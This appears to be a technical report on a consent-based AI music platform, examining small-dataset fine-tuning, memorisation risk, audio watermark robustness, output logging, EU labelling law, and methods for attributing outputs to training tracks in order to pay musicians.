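A base model also weakens the composer's warranties. She can compare an output with her own thirty tracks but usually not with the base model's training data, so if the base model has memorised a stranger's melody, she could sell it to a studio without recognising it. Clearing the rights to her own tracks doesn't reduce that risk. Khaos could answer most of these questions by naming every pretrained part of the Workshop, including the autoencoder and any tagger, and saying what each was trained on.

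### The argument for small datasets

Perry was arguing for small datasets before usable text-to-music systems existed. In *A Small-Data Mindset for Generative AI Creative Work*, Vigliensoni, Perry and Fiebrink (2022) objected to the assumption that more data always makes a better generative model. Most developers want a model that works for many people, so they need many examples, but an artist may want one that makes a single album and would have little use for a wide range of outputs.

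On this view, an artist controls what the model makes mainly by choosing its training examples. With thirty examples, she can pick each one herself, and adding or removing a few will noticeably change the output. A small model also trains quickly enough for her to listen to the result, change the examples and try again. With a million examples, nobody can listen to them all, and no single one noticeably affects the output.

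CJ Carr and Zack Zukowski, the duo Dadabots, trained a model called SampleRNN on one existing album at a time. They wanted to "overfit short timescale patterns" such as timbres and singers, and to underfit long ones such as riffs and song sections. Ideally the result would sound like the original band playing songs it had never written. A composer who sells music "in her own sound" wants much the same thing. Carr and Zukowski have since helped build a large base model and co-wrote the *Stable Audio 3* paper about it.

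Vigliensoni and colleagues supported their position paper with examples, not experiments. They counted some fine-tuning as a small-data method but said it was not always the right tool. Their argument was about artistic control more than consent, and one of their examples is an artist who fine-tuned Jukebox on tracks of 3ball, a Mexican style, collected from YouTube. Small datasets can also be unlicensed, so Khaos's clearance rule adds a requirement that does not follow from their argument.

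In 2025, Perry, Vigliensoni and Fiebrink returned to the subject with Bryan-Kinns, Wszeborowska and other colleagues. Their paper, *Leveraging small datasets for ethical and responsible AI music making*, reports on a July 2024 workshop of 148 musicians, researchers and industry people. Participants valued small datasets because musicians could keep them on their own computers, control the results more finely and trace authorship more easily. They described a small dataset as a set of examples consistent with one another, and did not settle on a size. One composer's battle cues might fit that description even if her complete works did not.

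Participants were less confident that such datasets could produce whole compositions. Some thought a small collection might be better for transferring a timbre, while another model did the composing. They also complained that people who don't program lacked ready-made tools, a gap the Workshop is clearly meant to fill. These views are informed opinion, since the participants' workshop collected discussions and case studies and did not test models against one another.

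Bryan-Kinns and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning gets rapidly worse as the target genre moves away from the music that trained the base model. A composer of orchestral trailer music would probably be fine, but one who writes in microtonal scales or for the Chinese qin might get music that uses her instruments in a different style. This is a problem for Khaos because a base model may be least useful to the composers with the most distinctive sound, who have the most to gain from selling it.

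Quick retraining also suits a consent-based scheme. Workshop participants wanted musicians to be able to withdraw permission, and retraining without a violinist's tracks is realistic for a collection of thirty tracks but rarely happens with a million. However, retraining an adapter would not remove anyone's music from the base model.

### What today's tools need

In 2022, a musician who wanted to train a model usually had to be a programmer or know one, but this has changed quickly. Gong, Song and colleagues (2026) describe an open model that generates full songs in *ACE-Step 1.5*, and say users can train a LoRA on "just a few songs" to capture their own style. The model can generate music on a graphics card with less than 4 GB of memory. Training typically needs more, because the software must hold intermediate results in memory while it works out how to adjust the weights.

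Fragmenta trains adapters for Stable Audio 3 on consumer graphics cards and includes versions for cards with little memory. After installation it runs offline, so Azimi can promise that musicians' data never leaves their devices. The app can load up to four adapters at once and set the strength of each. A composer could train one on her orchestral music and another on her electronic music, then blend them for a science-fiction game.

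Azimi sets no minimum amount of music and gives no training time. Training an adapter of a few million numbers on two hours of audio would probably take hours on a gaming graphics card. An ordinary office laptop might take days or run out of memory. Evans and colleagues report that a MacBook Pro can generate long pieces on its main processor, but training takes more computation. Khaos says the Workshop is free for any musician, though using it may require a fairly good computer.

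These tools also make part of Khaos's offer less unusual. A composer can already train a model at home, keep the adapter and pay nothing, although she still has to follow the base model's licence. Khaos has to offer something more through its consent forms, payments and customers, or through a Workshop that is much easier to use than these tools.

### A recognisable style and a narrow range

Thirty tracks by one composer can give a model a recognisable style because they have many features in common. Most of them may use the same cello and reverb and end on an unresolved chord, so training keeps adjusting the model's weights in the same direction. In a collection of a million songs by different people, the effects of those features would mostly average out.

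The same repetition limits the range of music the model can produce. Vigliensoni and colleagues acknowledge that small models cannot produce widely varying outputs. If the composer's tracks are nearly all battle music and a client wants a cheerful puzzle theme, a model trained from scratch may produce one that sounds threatening. A fine-tuned model can draw on its base model to produce a good theme, but that theme will have little of the composer's sound, which is what the client is paying for.

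A model overfits when it learns the details of its training examples at the expense of the patterns they share. Dadabots saw that the artist wants some overfitting, but memorisation, as in the Munich cases, goes further.

A small dataset makes memorisation easier because training repeats the same few tracks and the network may have enough weights to store them. After compression, the composer's two hours of music come to about 20 million numbers. The small Stable Audio 3 generator has 459 million weights, about 23 for each of those numbers, so full fine-tuning leaves plenty of room to store her entire catalogue. An adapter with 2.6 million weights has only about one for every eight numbers in the catalogue, so it must leave out much of the music.

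This comparison is rough, because a weight and a compressed audio value do not carry a fixed amount of information. It also doesn't mean that an adapter is safe, since copying far less than two hours of music can cause trouble. A ten-second theme is about 28,000 compressed numbers, roughly 1% of the adapter's size, and studios pay to have themes exclusively.

A composer can watch for overfitting by keeping a few tracks out of training. While the model is learning general patterns, its prediction error falls on both the training tracks and the held-out ones. If the error keeps falling on the training tracks but starts to rise on the others, the model is learning details that don't carry over, and she should stop training. If she has only thirty tracks, holding back three removes a tenth of her training data. She should also listen for her own melodies in the output, since this test can miss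 a single memorised phrase.

### Measurements of memorisation under LoRA

Wang and Li's experiments give some support to the idea that LoRA memorises less, but they tested text, using the language models GPT-2 and Llama 3.

In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific papers that had appeared after its original training, so that any copying would have to come from the fine-tuning. They made ten passes through the data, with between one and 20 copies of each text. They then generated 1,000 samples from each fine-tuned model and ran plagiarism-detection software on them. With full fine-tuning and 20 copies of each text, the rate of paraphrased plagiarism passed 50%. With LoRA at rank 16, it stayed close to zero, even though the model had been trained on each text 200 times.

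They also scored how close in meaning each sample was to the nearest training text, on a scale where 0.8 indicates strong similarity and 1 a near-perfect match. With five or more copies, full fine-tuning began to produce samples that scored close to 1. With 20 copies, LoRA's scores still clustered around 0.4 to 0.5.

This large difference is a good reason for a composer to prefer LoRA to full fine-tuning. But it would be a mistake to tell a client that a LoRA music model doesn't copy, because music may differ from text in this respect, and a listener can recognise a tune from seven or eight notes.

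How a model is prompted also affects whether it reproduces music from its training data. Wang and Li gave their models only a start-of-text marker and let them continue from there. GEMA, in its case against Suno, entered song titles and lyrics. A client who heard a piece on the composer's website and asks for "something like that one" is prompting more as GEMA did. If the composer included track titles in her training descriptions, the client might even type the title that the model learned.

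The choice of measure can also change the result. Wang and Li found almost no plagiarism when they retrained only the final layers of a model. Mireshghallah and colleagues, using different tests in 2022, had rated this method the most prone to memorisation.

The low scores may also be a drawback for a composer. Fine-tuning with LoRA moved the models' outputs only slightly closer to the training texts. Wang and Li count this as a success because they want to protect private data, and the models still did their tasks well. A composer wants her model's output to become much closer to her music. If the first attempt sounds generic, she will train for longer, raise the rank or turn up α, and each of these probably makes copying more likely. The useful measurement for Khaos would be how much a model copies at the settings where listeners can recognise the composer.

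An audit could search a model's outputs for copied tracks before it goes on sale. Boucher does not say whether Khaos runs one.

### Where the model runs when a client pays

Training at home leaves open where the model runs once fans and clients start using it through the Listening Space.

The simplest arrangement would be for Khaos to run the model on its own or rented servers. Clients could use it at any hour, and Khaos could enforce the composer's limits, log each request and watermark the audio before delivering it. A shared base model would also make hosting more practical. Khaos could load one base model for everyone and store 5 MB adapters for all 200 early-access composers in about 1 GB. Two hundred full copies of the small Stable Audio 3 generator would take about 180 GB.

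But Khaos would then hold a working copy of every model, and the phrase "on their own machine" would apply only to training. The composer would need to know who at the company can open the file, which cloud provider stores it, and whether Khaos deletes it when she leaves. If she retrains the model after the violinist withdraws, Khaos also has to delete the old version from the servers. Boucher does not say whether the cost of computing comes out of Khaos's share.

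Running the model on the composer's computer would keep the weights with her. It would also require her to keep the computer on, connected and secure, and a client's request could arrive while she was using it to finish a score. Khaos would have to trust software on her machine to log and watermark every output, and a composer might tamper with that software to avoid paying her cellist.

Sending the model to the client would be cheap and fast, but once the client had the file, the composer could enforce her limits only through a contract.

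A composer who is nervous about all three could keep the model private. She could still work the way Green pitches, generating audio at home and finishing it herself, and then send the studio the finished track as she would have done before. But she would lose the income from fans and clients who would otherwise use the model directly. It is also unclear whether Khaos would log her private use, and therefore whether the cellist would be paid for it.

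## Watermarking and logging each output

Boucher says studios get "consent and a paper trail" from Khaos today. The paper trail consists of a watermark in the audio and a log entry stored separately. Boucher doesn't name the watermarking method, list what the log contains or say how long Khaos keeps it. Published watermarks have well-documented weaknesses, including some that arise with the kind of editing Green expects composers to do.

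### How a neural watermark works

A neural watermark uses two networks. The embedder adds a faint signal to a piece of audio to carry a short code, such as 16 ones and zeros. The detector takes any audio file and estimates whether it contains a watermark and, if so, what the code is.

Developers usually train the two networks together. The embedder marks a clip, the training software damages it with noise, compression or another edit, and the detector tries to read the code. The software then adjusts both networks to reduce a total error, which in simplified form is

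L = aQ + bD + cM.

Q measures how much the mark changes the sound, D measures errors in detecting whether a mark is present, and M measures errors in the code. The developers choose a, b and c. A high value of a gives a quiet but fragile mark, while high values of b and c give a tougher mark that listeners are more likely to hear.

Lanzendörfer, Fearne and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on stereo music in *Multi-bit Audio Watermarking*. They asked 40 people to rate the sound quality of short excerpts out of 100. Unmarked music scored 89 and music marked with SilentCipher scored 86, but its codes survived editing worst of the four methods tested. Two popular methods, WavMark and AudioSeal, scored 59 and 57, only a little above music with everything over 7 kHz removed (53). Both work on audio sampled at 16 kHz, which cannot hold frequencies above 8 kHz, so lost treble may explain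 much of the drop. The researchers' own method, Timbru, scored 66 and had the lowest average error rate, but took about an hour to mark each ten-second excerpt.

### False alarms and misread codes

A detector's true positive rate is the share of marked clips it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked clips it wrongly flags. The first figure means little without the second. In one test in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), WavMark's detector flagged every clip, marked or unmarked, after a filter had removed the high frequencies.

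Even a 1% false positive rate is too high for searching a large catalogue. If a publisher scans 100,000 tracks and 100 of them contain a Khaos watermark, the detector will wrongly flag about 1,000 tracks and correctly flag at most 100.

Bit accuracy is the share of the code's digits that the detector reads correctly. Guessing scores about 50%, so that is the baseline for comparison. At 95% bit accuracy, the detector would read all 16 digits correctly only about 44% of the time (0.95^16), assuming the errors are independent. One wrong digit can point to a different log entry, so the most useful figure for Khaos is how often the detector reads the whole code correctly.

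Sixteen binary digits allow only 65,536 codes. If every output needed its own code, Khaos's 200 early-access composers would use them up after about 330 outputs each. Khaos could use longer codes, but Lanzendörfer and colleagues found that these tend to survive editing less well.

### What survives ordinary editing

*A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (Özer, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested four public methods against 20 kinds of damage to music, speech and environmental sounds. The table gives results from the stricter setting, in which the damage was generally audible but still acceptable to expert listeners. Each figure is the share of cases in which the detector recovered the whole code.

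| Edit | AudioSeal | SilentCipher | Timbre | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 92% | 14% | 92% | 29% |
| AAC compression | 96% | 75% | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Ogg compression, common in games | 95% | 22% | 97% | 79% |
| Equalisation | 39% | 69% | 99% or more | 98% |
| Limiting (turning down the loudest peaks) | 88% | 49% | 95% | 90% |
| Reverb | 22% | 45% | 57% | 73% |
| Time-stretching | 72% | 0% | 90% | 60% |
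| Descript Audio Codec, a neural codec | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Timbre did best on most of these edits but worst on all three of the researchers' sound-quality measures. The equalisation used gains of less than 1 dB, and mixing engineers often make much larger changes. AudioSeal's code never survived a polarity flip, which turns the waveform upside down and is normally inaudible. Resampling did little harm. When Lanzendörfer and colleagues converted music from 44.1 to 32 kHz, all four methods they tested misread fewer than 2% of digits.

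Neural codecs are the hardest case because they discard details that listeners won't miss, which is where watermarks are hidden. In *MusicMark*, Yun, Yun and colleagues (2026) therefore add the code while the model generates the music, instead of afterwards. They built their system on an earlier version of the ACE-Step song model and tested it against 20 edits. The whole code survived 87% of the time on average, compared with 40% for a version of AudioSeal trained on the same music and edits.

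Neural codecs still damaged the watermark. The whole code survived EnCodec 85% of the time, but survived two other codecs only 34% and 26% of the time. The detector could still tell marked songs from unmarked ones after all three. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different method. After four passes through EnCodec, the detector caught 89% of marked clips but recovered only 25% of the full codes. A damaged file may therefore still be identifiable as a model's output even when it can no longer be matched to its log entry.

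People who set out to remove a watermark can often succeed, so a missing mark does not show that a human made the music.

### What happens when the composer edits a cue

Suppose the composer generates a two-minute cue, Khaos watermarks and logs it, and the studio then asks for another 90 seconds. If the Workshop resembles Stable Audio 3, extending the cue sends the existing audio through an autoencoder, which works much like a neural codec. This routine use of Khaos could therefore remove the first watermark. Khaos can watermark the longer version, but the new log entry has to refer to the old one so that the longer version can be traced back to the original.

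If Khaos extends a two-minute cue that the composer wrote herself and watermarks the whole file, a detector will flag her part as AI-generated too. AudioSeal can locate a watermark within a recording, so Khaos could in principle mark only the extension.

She then cuts the opening bars, slows the cue slightly to fit a scene, adds reverb and exports it. The effect of a cut on the watermark can depend on where she makes it. In *CRAW* (2026), AudioSeal scored 0.995 out of 1 after cuts to the middle or end of a clip, but only 0.10 after cuts to the beginning. Speed changes remain difficult for every method tested in *NeuMark* (2026).

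Most published tests apply one edit at a time, and their results can be a poor guide to whether a watermark will survive in a finished cue. In Yun and colleagues' tests, SilentCipher's whole code survived 75% of the time after a cut and 97% of the time after software replaced the singer's voice. It survived both edits together only 13% of the time, compared with about 72% if the two effects were independent.

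Next she records a live cello over the cue. Özer and colleagues found that watermarks were robust to background noise, but the noise they tested was at least 20 dB quieter than the recording, and a solo cello might be as loud as the rest of the cue. If she instead hires string players to perform the model's melody and deletes the generated audio, no audio watermark can survive. Developers can also hide a mark in the notes of a MIDI file, but *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (2025) calls this ineffective for music distributed as recordings.

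The watermark therefore cannot show whether a finished track is still human-authored, as Khaos says it is. Slowing a generated cue by a few per cent may destroy the mark, though it adds almost no authorship. If a composer writes a new melody over a generated drum part, the mark may survive even though the melody adds a lot of authorship.

None of this affects the log entry, but the entry describes only what the model produced. The composer needs her own records to show what she changed. The music distributor RouteNote advises musicians to keep everything they supplied to an AI system, the original output, and each version of the project.

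### What a studio's lawyers need from the log

Suppose that two years after the game's release, a stranger claims that its main theme copies his song. To answer him, the studio's lawyers would need the log to hold at least the following:

- **The model and its version.** If the composer retrained her model after a violinist withdrew, the lawyers must know which version made the cue. If there is a base model, they need its name too.
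- **The time.** If Khaos logged the cue before the stranger released his song, copying is very unlikely.
- **The user and the licence.** These show who obtained the cue and what they could do with it.
- **The full request.** This includes the text, any audio the client supplied and the settings. It would show whether somebody had asked for "something like" the stranger's song. If the log also holds the random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise), Khaos could rerun the request and check that it produces the same cue.
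- **The sources.** The lawyers need a list of the training tracks, the signed consents and the estimate of which tracks shaped the cue.

Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that records of sources do not establish complete legal clearance or prove that every creator took part willingly. They also say that a watermark does not prove permission. Lawyers would therefore want to see the signed forms as well as a log entry marked "cleared".

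The log also needs a reliable link to the audio. A cryptographic hash is a short number that software computes from every bit of a file. It can confirm that the studio has exactly the file that Khaos delivered, but it changes if someone converts the file to MP3. An acoustic fingerprint summarises how the music sounds, so it can match a compressed copy to the original. The watermark can lead to the right log entry if its code survives. Khaos would do best to use all three, because each can work where another fails.

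English law generally allows six years to sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract, and a game can stay on sale for much longer. Khaos is a new company funded by its founder and may not last that long, so a careful studio would ask for its own signed copy of each log entry on delivery. The studio would also want the log kept confidential, since a request for "final boss music" could reveal an unannounced game.

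### Who keeps the log on a home computer

A composer who runs the model on her own computer controls its log, and Khaos would have to trust it. With an offline tool such as Azimi's Fragmenta, nobody else has a record of what the model made unless the musician shares one.

As a compromise, the composer's software could write the full entry on her computer and send only its hash to Khaos, which would store it with the time. Khaos would learn nothing about the music, but if she later changed the entry, it would no longer match the hash. Numbering the entries would expose deletions. However, no such system can reveal an output that the software never logged.

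The watermark has the same weakness, because the composer could switch it off. Yun and colleagues point out that when marking is a separate step after generation, a user can skip it. Marking need not take much computing power. The system in *CochlearMark* (2026) uses a 145 KB model and marks audio faster than real time on an ordinary processor.

Building the mark into the model makes this harder. *P2Mark* (2025) puts the watermark into the parameters of a speech generator. Another approach is to mark the training music. In *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models*, Tralie, Amery and colleagues (2025) hid inaudible echoes in training recordings and found that they survived in models that turn one sound into another, including RAVE. If this also worked for a Khaos model, the composer could hide an echo in her thirty tracks. If someone then stole the model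 and sold its music, the echo would help show where the music came from, but not which request produced it.

### Other labelling schemes and EU law

Other companies besides Khaos are turning to watermarks for AI music. Suno said in August 2026 that it planned to add watermarks and fingerprints (Gil, 2026, *AI Music Startup Suno Is Adding a Watermark to Songs*). The changes seem aimed mainly at people who upload AI songs in bulk and use bots to collect royalties. SonicOrigin, a company that marks recordings, says its watermark can carry ownership details and terms for AI training, and that software can recover it from two seconds of audio. Making Scene's *When the Recording Carries the License* treats these as the company's claims, not established facts.

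Other schemes attach information to the file instead of hiding it in the sound. C2PA, an open standard for recording where media came from, uses signed metadata, so software can detect whether anyone has altered the record. The metadata can hold far more than a 16-digit code, but exporting the file from a program that doesn't support the standard can remove it. Spotify favours voluntary disclosure by creators, rights holders and distributors, according to Water & Music. That could cover a melody that a model wrote and humans performed, but it depends on people being honest.

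Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output as artificially generated in a machine-readable format. Systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 must comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Khaos launched in December, so it gets no extra time. Being based in London does not exempt it if it offers the system in the EU.

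In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how providers can comply. According to Emerging Europe's *Europe’s AI labelling rules arrive*, the code relies on both signed metadata and an inaudible watermark, and makes fingerprinting or logging optional. Khaos has announced the watermark and the log. Boucher writes that every output "carries a record of where it came from", which could mean signed metadata, but he doesn't say so.

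It is also unclear who would have this duty. The law firm Cobalt describes providers as the developers of AI systems. Khaos builds the tool, but a composer who trains a model and offers it to the public under her own name might count as a provider too. Khaos and the composer should agree in their contract who is responsible for the marking.

A studio that uses an ordinary instrumental cue probably has no separate duty to tell players about it, since the Act's disclosure rules for users of AI systems mainly cover deepfakes and text on matters of public interest. The marking duty exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Removing the piano from a cue might qualify for this exemption, but generating another 90 seconds of music almost certainly would not.

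## Tracing an output to the tracks that shaped it

Khaos has to know which training tracks shaped a finished cue before it can pay anyone. A watermark can link the cue to its log entry, but it doesn't identify those tracks. Researchers call this problem attribution, which Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* defines as linking an AI output to the training inputs that influenced it.

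Suppose a composer trained her model on 20 tracks, and a client asks it for a slow, tense cello cue. Kim and colleagues describe three ways to find the tracks behind the result. Influence estimation estimates how the cue would have differed if a given track had been missing from the training data. Similarity search compares the cue with all 20 tracks and picks out the most similar. If someone gives the model a recording to work from, an input record identifies that recording.

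These approaches can identify different tracks for the same cue. If the cue has the tempo and reverb of track 4, a similarity search will probably pick track 4, even if the model learned slow cello mostly from track 11. If the client supplied track 7 as a reference, the input record will list track 7. According to Music Business Worldwide's *What does an attribution engine actually do?*, publishers and artists can hardly trust the credits unless the industry agrees on how to weigh similarity, causality and perceptual resemblance.

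Boucher doesn't say which approach Khaos takes. The title of the company's working paper, *Measured Influence*, suggests influence estimation, but a title is weak evidence.

### What 87p in the pound could mean

According to Boucher, Khaos's figure of 87p to 90p in the pound comes from pre-registered tests, meaning that the testers wrote down in advance what they would measure. This makes it harder to run many tests and report only the best. Khaos has also published the results, including the failures, in *Measured Influence*. These are good signs, and few start-ups do as much. But Boucher's article doesn't give the design of the tests, the number of tracks, the methods Khaos compared its own with, or the failures, and the figure is hard to interpret without these details.

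The number of tracks matters because it determines what a method could score with an even split, which requires no information about which track shaped the output. An even split gives the right track 50p if there are two tracks but only 5p if there are 20, in which case 88p would be more than 17 times as much.

An even split is also a weak baseline. If the test outputs sounded a lot like their sources, a free program that compares recordings might assign 80p to the right track, and Khaos's method would then add only a few pence. Composers would learn more from a comparison with a simple similarity search than from a comparison with guessing.

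Very different errors can produce the same average of 88p. One method might give the right track 88p every time and spread the remaining 12p over the other 19 tracks, at about 0.6p each. Another might give the whole pound to a single track and choose the right one 88% of the time. With the second method, about one payment in eight would go entirely to the wrong people, though a violinist might not notice the difference over a year of steady sales.

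The word "correct" needs the most explanation because it depends on how Khaos chose the right answers. Khaos could have asked a model for a variation on track 4 and counted track 4 as correct. It could have requested a trumpet solo when only one track in the catalogue had a trumpet, and counted that track. Or it could have retrained the model without each track in turn and counted the track whose removal made the biggest difference. A method might easily recognise the source of a variation but do badly when checked against retraining.

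All of these tests have one correct track per output, which also fits Boucher's wording. Ordinary outputs probably draw on several tracks, since the composer is selling music in her general sound. If 60% of a cue's character comes from track 4 and 40% from track 11, the right payments are 60p and 40p, and a method that assigns 88p to track 4 has overpaid it by 28p. It is unclear whether anyone can measure such shares. A method that concentrates the money on one track will do well in these tests, but it may be a poor way to pay for blends.

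If the Workshop uses a base model, a method that always divides the full £1 among the composer's 20 tracks also hides whatever the base model contributed.

### Defining influence by leaving a track out

Researchers usually define a track's influence by comparing two models, one trained with the track and one without it. They compare the models' loss, which measures how badly each model predicts a piece of music. For the noise-removing models described earlier, the loss is the prediction error that training reduces. A low loss on a cue means the model is likely to produce music like it.

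Let w be the weights after training on all 20 tracks, and let w₋ᵢ be the weights after training on every track except track i. The influence of track i on an output y is

I(i, y) = L(y; w₋ᵢ) − L(y; w),

where L is the loss. Suppose the full model's loss on the cello cue is 2.0. Without track 4 it rises to 2.3, so track 4 has an influence of 0.3. Without track 11 it rises to 2.1, an influence of 0.1. Influence can also be negative. If track 7 is all drums, leaving it out might reduce the loss to 1.95, because track 7 was making cello music slightly less likely.

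This definition is good because it concerns cause and not just resemblance, but it can go badly wrong when tracks overlap. Suppose tracks 4 and 11 share a theme, and the cue uses it. Leaving out either track changes little, because the model still learns the theme from the other. Both tracks therefore have an influence near zero, although the cue depends on the model being trained on at least one of them. Game composers reuse themes throughout a score, so this would happen often.

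The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, deals with overlap by averaging what a track adds to every possible combination of the others. Twenty tracks have about a million combinations. If training on each one takes three hours, the exact calculation would take about 360 years on one computer, so users have to estimate the value from a sample of combinations.

Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same tracks give slightly different models. Han and colleagues note in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* that the measured effect of removing a single training example can vary between runs. A careful tester therefore averages the results of repeated runs or removes several examples at once.

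### Is retraining affordable for one composer?

Leave-one-out retraining requires one additional training run per track. This makes it impractical for a large commercial model trained on a million tracks, but the composer's 20 tracks require only 20 additional runs.

If training one adapter takes three hours on a gaming graphics card, the extra runs take 60 hours. Repeating everything five times, including the full model, takes about 13 days. The 105 adapters would fit in about half a gigabyte, and the composer could use them for every cue her model made, because each new cue needs only a loss calculation under each adapter. She would have to start again whenever she added or withdrew a track.

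This may be the most important technical advantage of small catalogues for a company like Khaos. The company could measure influence directly by retraining, or retrain on a few catalogues to check a faster method. Boucher does not say whether it does either. Retraining an adapter would still not measure the influence of the music used to train the base model.

### Estimating influence from gradients

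Most researchers cannot afford to retrain their models repeatedly, so they estimate influence from gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training software uses it to decide which way to move the weights.

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on track i, and g_y the gradient of the loss on the output. A small training step of size η on track i changes the loss on the output by approximately

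−η (gᵢ · g_y),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from track i makes the output more likely, so track i should get a high score.

The simplest method, GradDot, uses this dot product as the score. Grad-Cos uses only the angle between the two gradients, so a track can't score highly just because its gradient is large. TracIn adds up the dot products from several points during training.

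TRAK first compresses the gradients by random projection and then weights the dot product. In simplified form, its score is

T(i, y) = g_yᵀ (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹ gᵢ,

where G contains the compressed gradients of all the training examples, I is the identity matrix and λ controls the weighting, which gets stronger as λ gets smaller. The term in the middle plays down directions that many training examples share. If nearly all 20 tracks push the model towards the same reverb, then reverb is poor evidence for any one of them. TRAK discounts it and gives more weight to something distinctive, such as an unusual bowing style on track 4. (Real gradient directions rarely correspond to anything so easy to name.) TRAK can also average its scores over several separately trained models.

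Other methods, including LoGra and FactGraSS, start by estimating how the finished weights would change if a track counted slightly more in training. The exact calculation needs a matrix with a row and a column for each weight. Even for the adapter with 2.6 million weights, that matrix would have nearly 7 trillion entries, so these methods use approximations.

Researchers at Sony have tried a different shortcut called unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to imitate the effect of removing music from its training data, without retraining it. Complete Music Update (2026) reported a fairly big gap between what their paper demonstrates and the headline about it in the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei.

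### Checking the estimates against retraining

The usual test for these methods is the linear datamodeling score. Testers draw many random subsets of the training data and retrain the model on each one. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its tracks to estimate how well the retrained model will predict a given output. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the retrained models' actual performance, averaged over many outputs. It is 1 if the estimates rank the subsets perfectly and about 0 if they are useless.

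A tester might retrain the model on 50 random sets of ten tracks from the composer's catalogue. If the sets with both track 4 and track 11 have the highest totals, and the models trained on those sets also predict the cello cue best, the method scores well. At three hours each, the 50 runs would take about six days.

In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) reported scores for four methods on a model that generates piano music as notes instead of audio. The test covered 5,000 segments of training music. TRAK, averaged over ten models, scored 0.318, TracIn 0.149, Grad-Cos 0.112 and GradDot 0.089.

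TRAK is clearly the best of the four, but its correlation of 0.318 is still weak. Loosely speaking, it accounts for about a tenth of the variation in what the retrained models do. That might be good enough to find tracks worth investigating, but it would be a poor basis for deciding exactly what a cellist earns.

In *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues propose paying creators according to attribution scores. Kim and colleagues warn that such schemes are sensitive to errors in the scores.

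### Tracks that score highly for every output

A method used to set payments should also produce different scores for different outputs. In *ARIA*, Han and colleagues checked this on a larger model that generates audio in three stages, first a rough outline, then coarse detail, then fine detail. They scored the training music against 7,148 outputs at each stage and measured how similar the patterns of scores were between outputs, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

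| Method | Outline | Coarse detail | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| FactGraSS | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| LoGra | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

At 0.99, TRAK returns nearly the same tracks whatever the model generates. TRAK did best on the piano model, so a good result on one model doesn't guarantee a good result on another, or even at every stage of the same model.

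Han and colleagues suggest using checks like this where retraining costs too much. They say all four of their checks rank the piano methods in the same order as the linear datamodeling scores. Their results support this for only two checks, while the other two rank GradDot above Grad-Cos. A low figure also doesn't prove that a method is accurate, since random scores would differ from one output to the next too.

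The November 2026 study *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* shows how much of a typical score has nothing to do with the particular output. Han and colleagues fine-tuned four music models on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks, generated 480 outputs from each and applied six attribution methods. After putting the scores on a common scale, they split each one into three parts:

score = global + group + specific.

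The global part is a segment's average score over all 480 outputs. The group part is how much higher or lower the segment's average is for a cluster of outputs with similar patterns of scores. The specific part is the rest of the segment's score for a single output.

With TRAK's standard setting, the global part made up 2% to 4% of the variation in the scores, depending on the model. With GradDot it made up 11% to 40%, and with TracIn 14% to 65%. Chance alone would produce about 0.2%.

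If Khaos used a method like TracIn, track 4 might get a share of every payment, even when a client had ordered a cheerful puzzle theme. That could be fair if the model learned something from track 4 that it uses all the time. Han and colleagues compare the global part to a general payment for training rather than for one output. But a receipt listing track 4 as an influence on the puzzle theme would be misleading.

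They also tested whether the three parts reflect anything real. For each part, they removed the 3,000 highest-scoring segments, a tenth of the training data, and fine-tuned the models again. In every case, the targeted outputs became less likely than the comparison predicted. The effects were small. When they removed the segments with the highest specific scores under TRAK, the average probability of each piece of audio code fell by about 0.3% to 2.3% more for the targeted outputs than for similar ones. A single track would presumably matter more in a training set of 20 tracks than in one of 10,000.

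The specific part depends on how the researchers group the outputs. When they grouped by genre instead of by patterns of scores, about half of the top 50 segments changed under GradDot, Grad-Cos and TracIn, and 20% to 36% changed under the other methods. The specific part seems like the natural basis for paying per output, but the choice of grouping could change which musicians are paid, even when the scores are the same.

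All four models generate audio one code at a time. In a diffusion model, the attribution of an output changes from one denoising step to the next, so the methods need adapting. If the Workshop resembles Stable Audio 3, Khaos has had to solve this problem too.

### Searching for similar music

Similarity search takes much less computation and works without access to the model's weights. An encoder, a network trained to represent music, turns each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. Recordings with similar embeddings should sound alike. The software ranks every training track by how close its embedding is to the output's. Kim and colleagues report that the rankings from an earlier search of this kind largely agreed with the judgments of human listeners.

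Two pieces can sound alike without one having influenced the other. Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Attribution-by-design*, and it applies strongly to music, where thousands of unrelated pieces share a chord progression. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared similarity with estimated influence in *Computational Copyright*, a proposal for royalties on AI music. According to a summary by Han and colleagues, the two measures matched poorly on average but agreed on the most influential tracks, and some similar-sounding tracks had a negative influence. A similarity search might therefore be quite good at finding the main source but poor at dividing the remaining royalties among the other tracks.

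The choice of encoder also affects who gets the credit. In *ARIA*, Han and colleagues measured how closely each encoder's main ranking followed different aspects of the music, where 1 is a perfect match. The encoder MERT scored 0.90 for timbre, 0.68 for harmony and 0.32 for rhythm. A search built on MERT would probably favour the cellist whose tone the output shares over the co-writer who supplied the chords.

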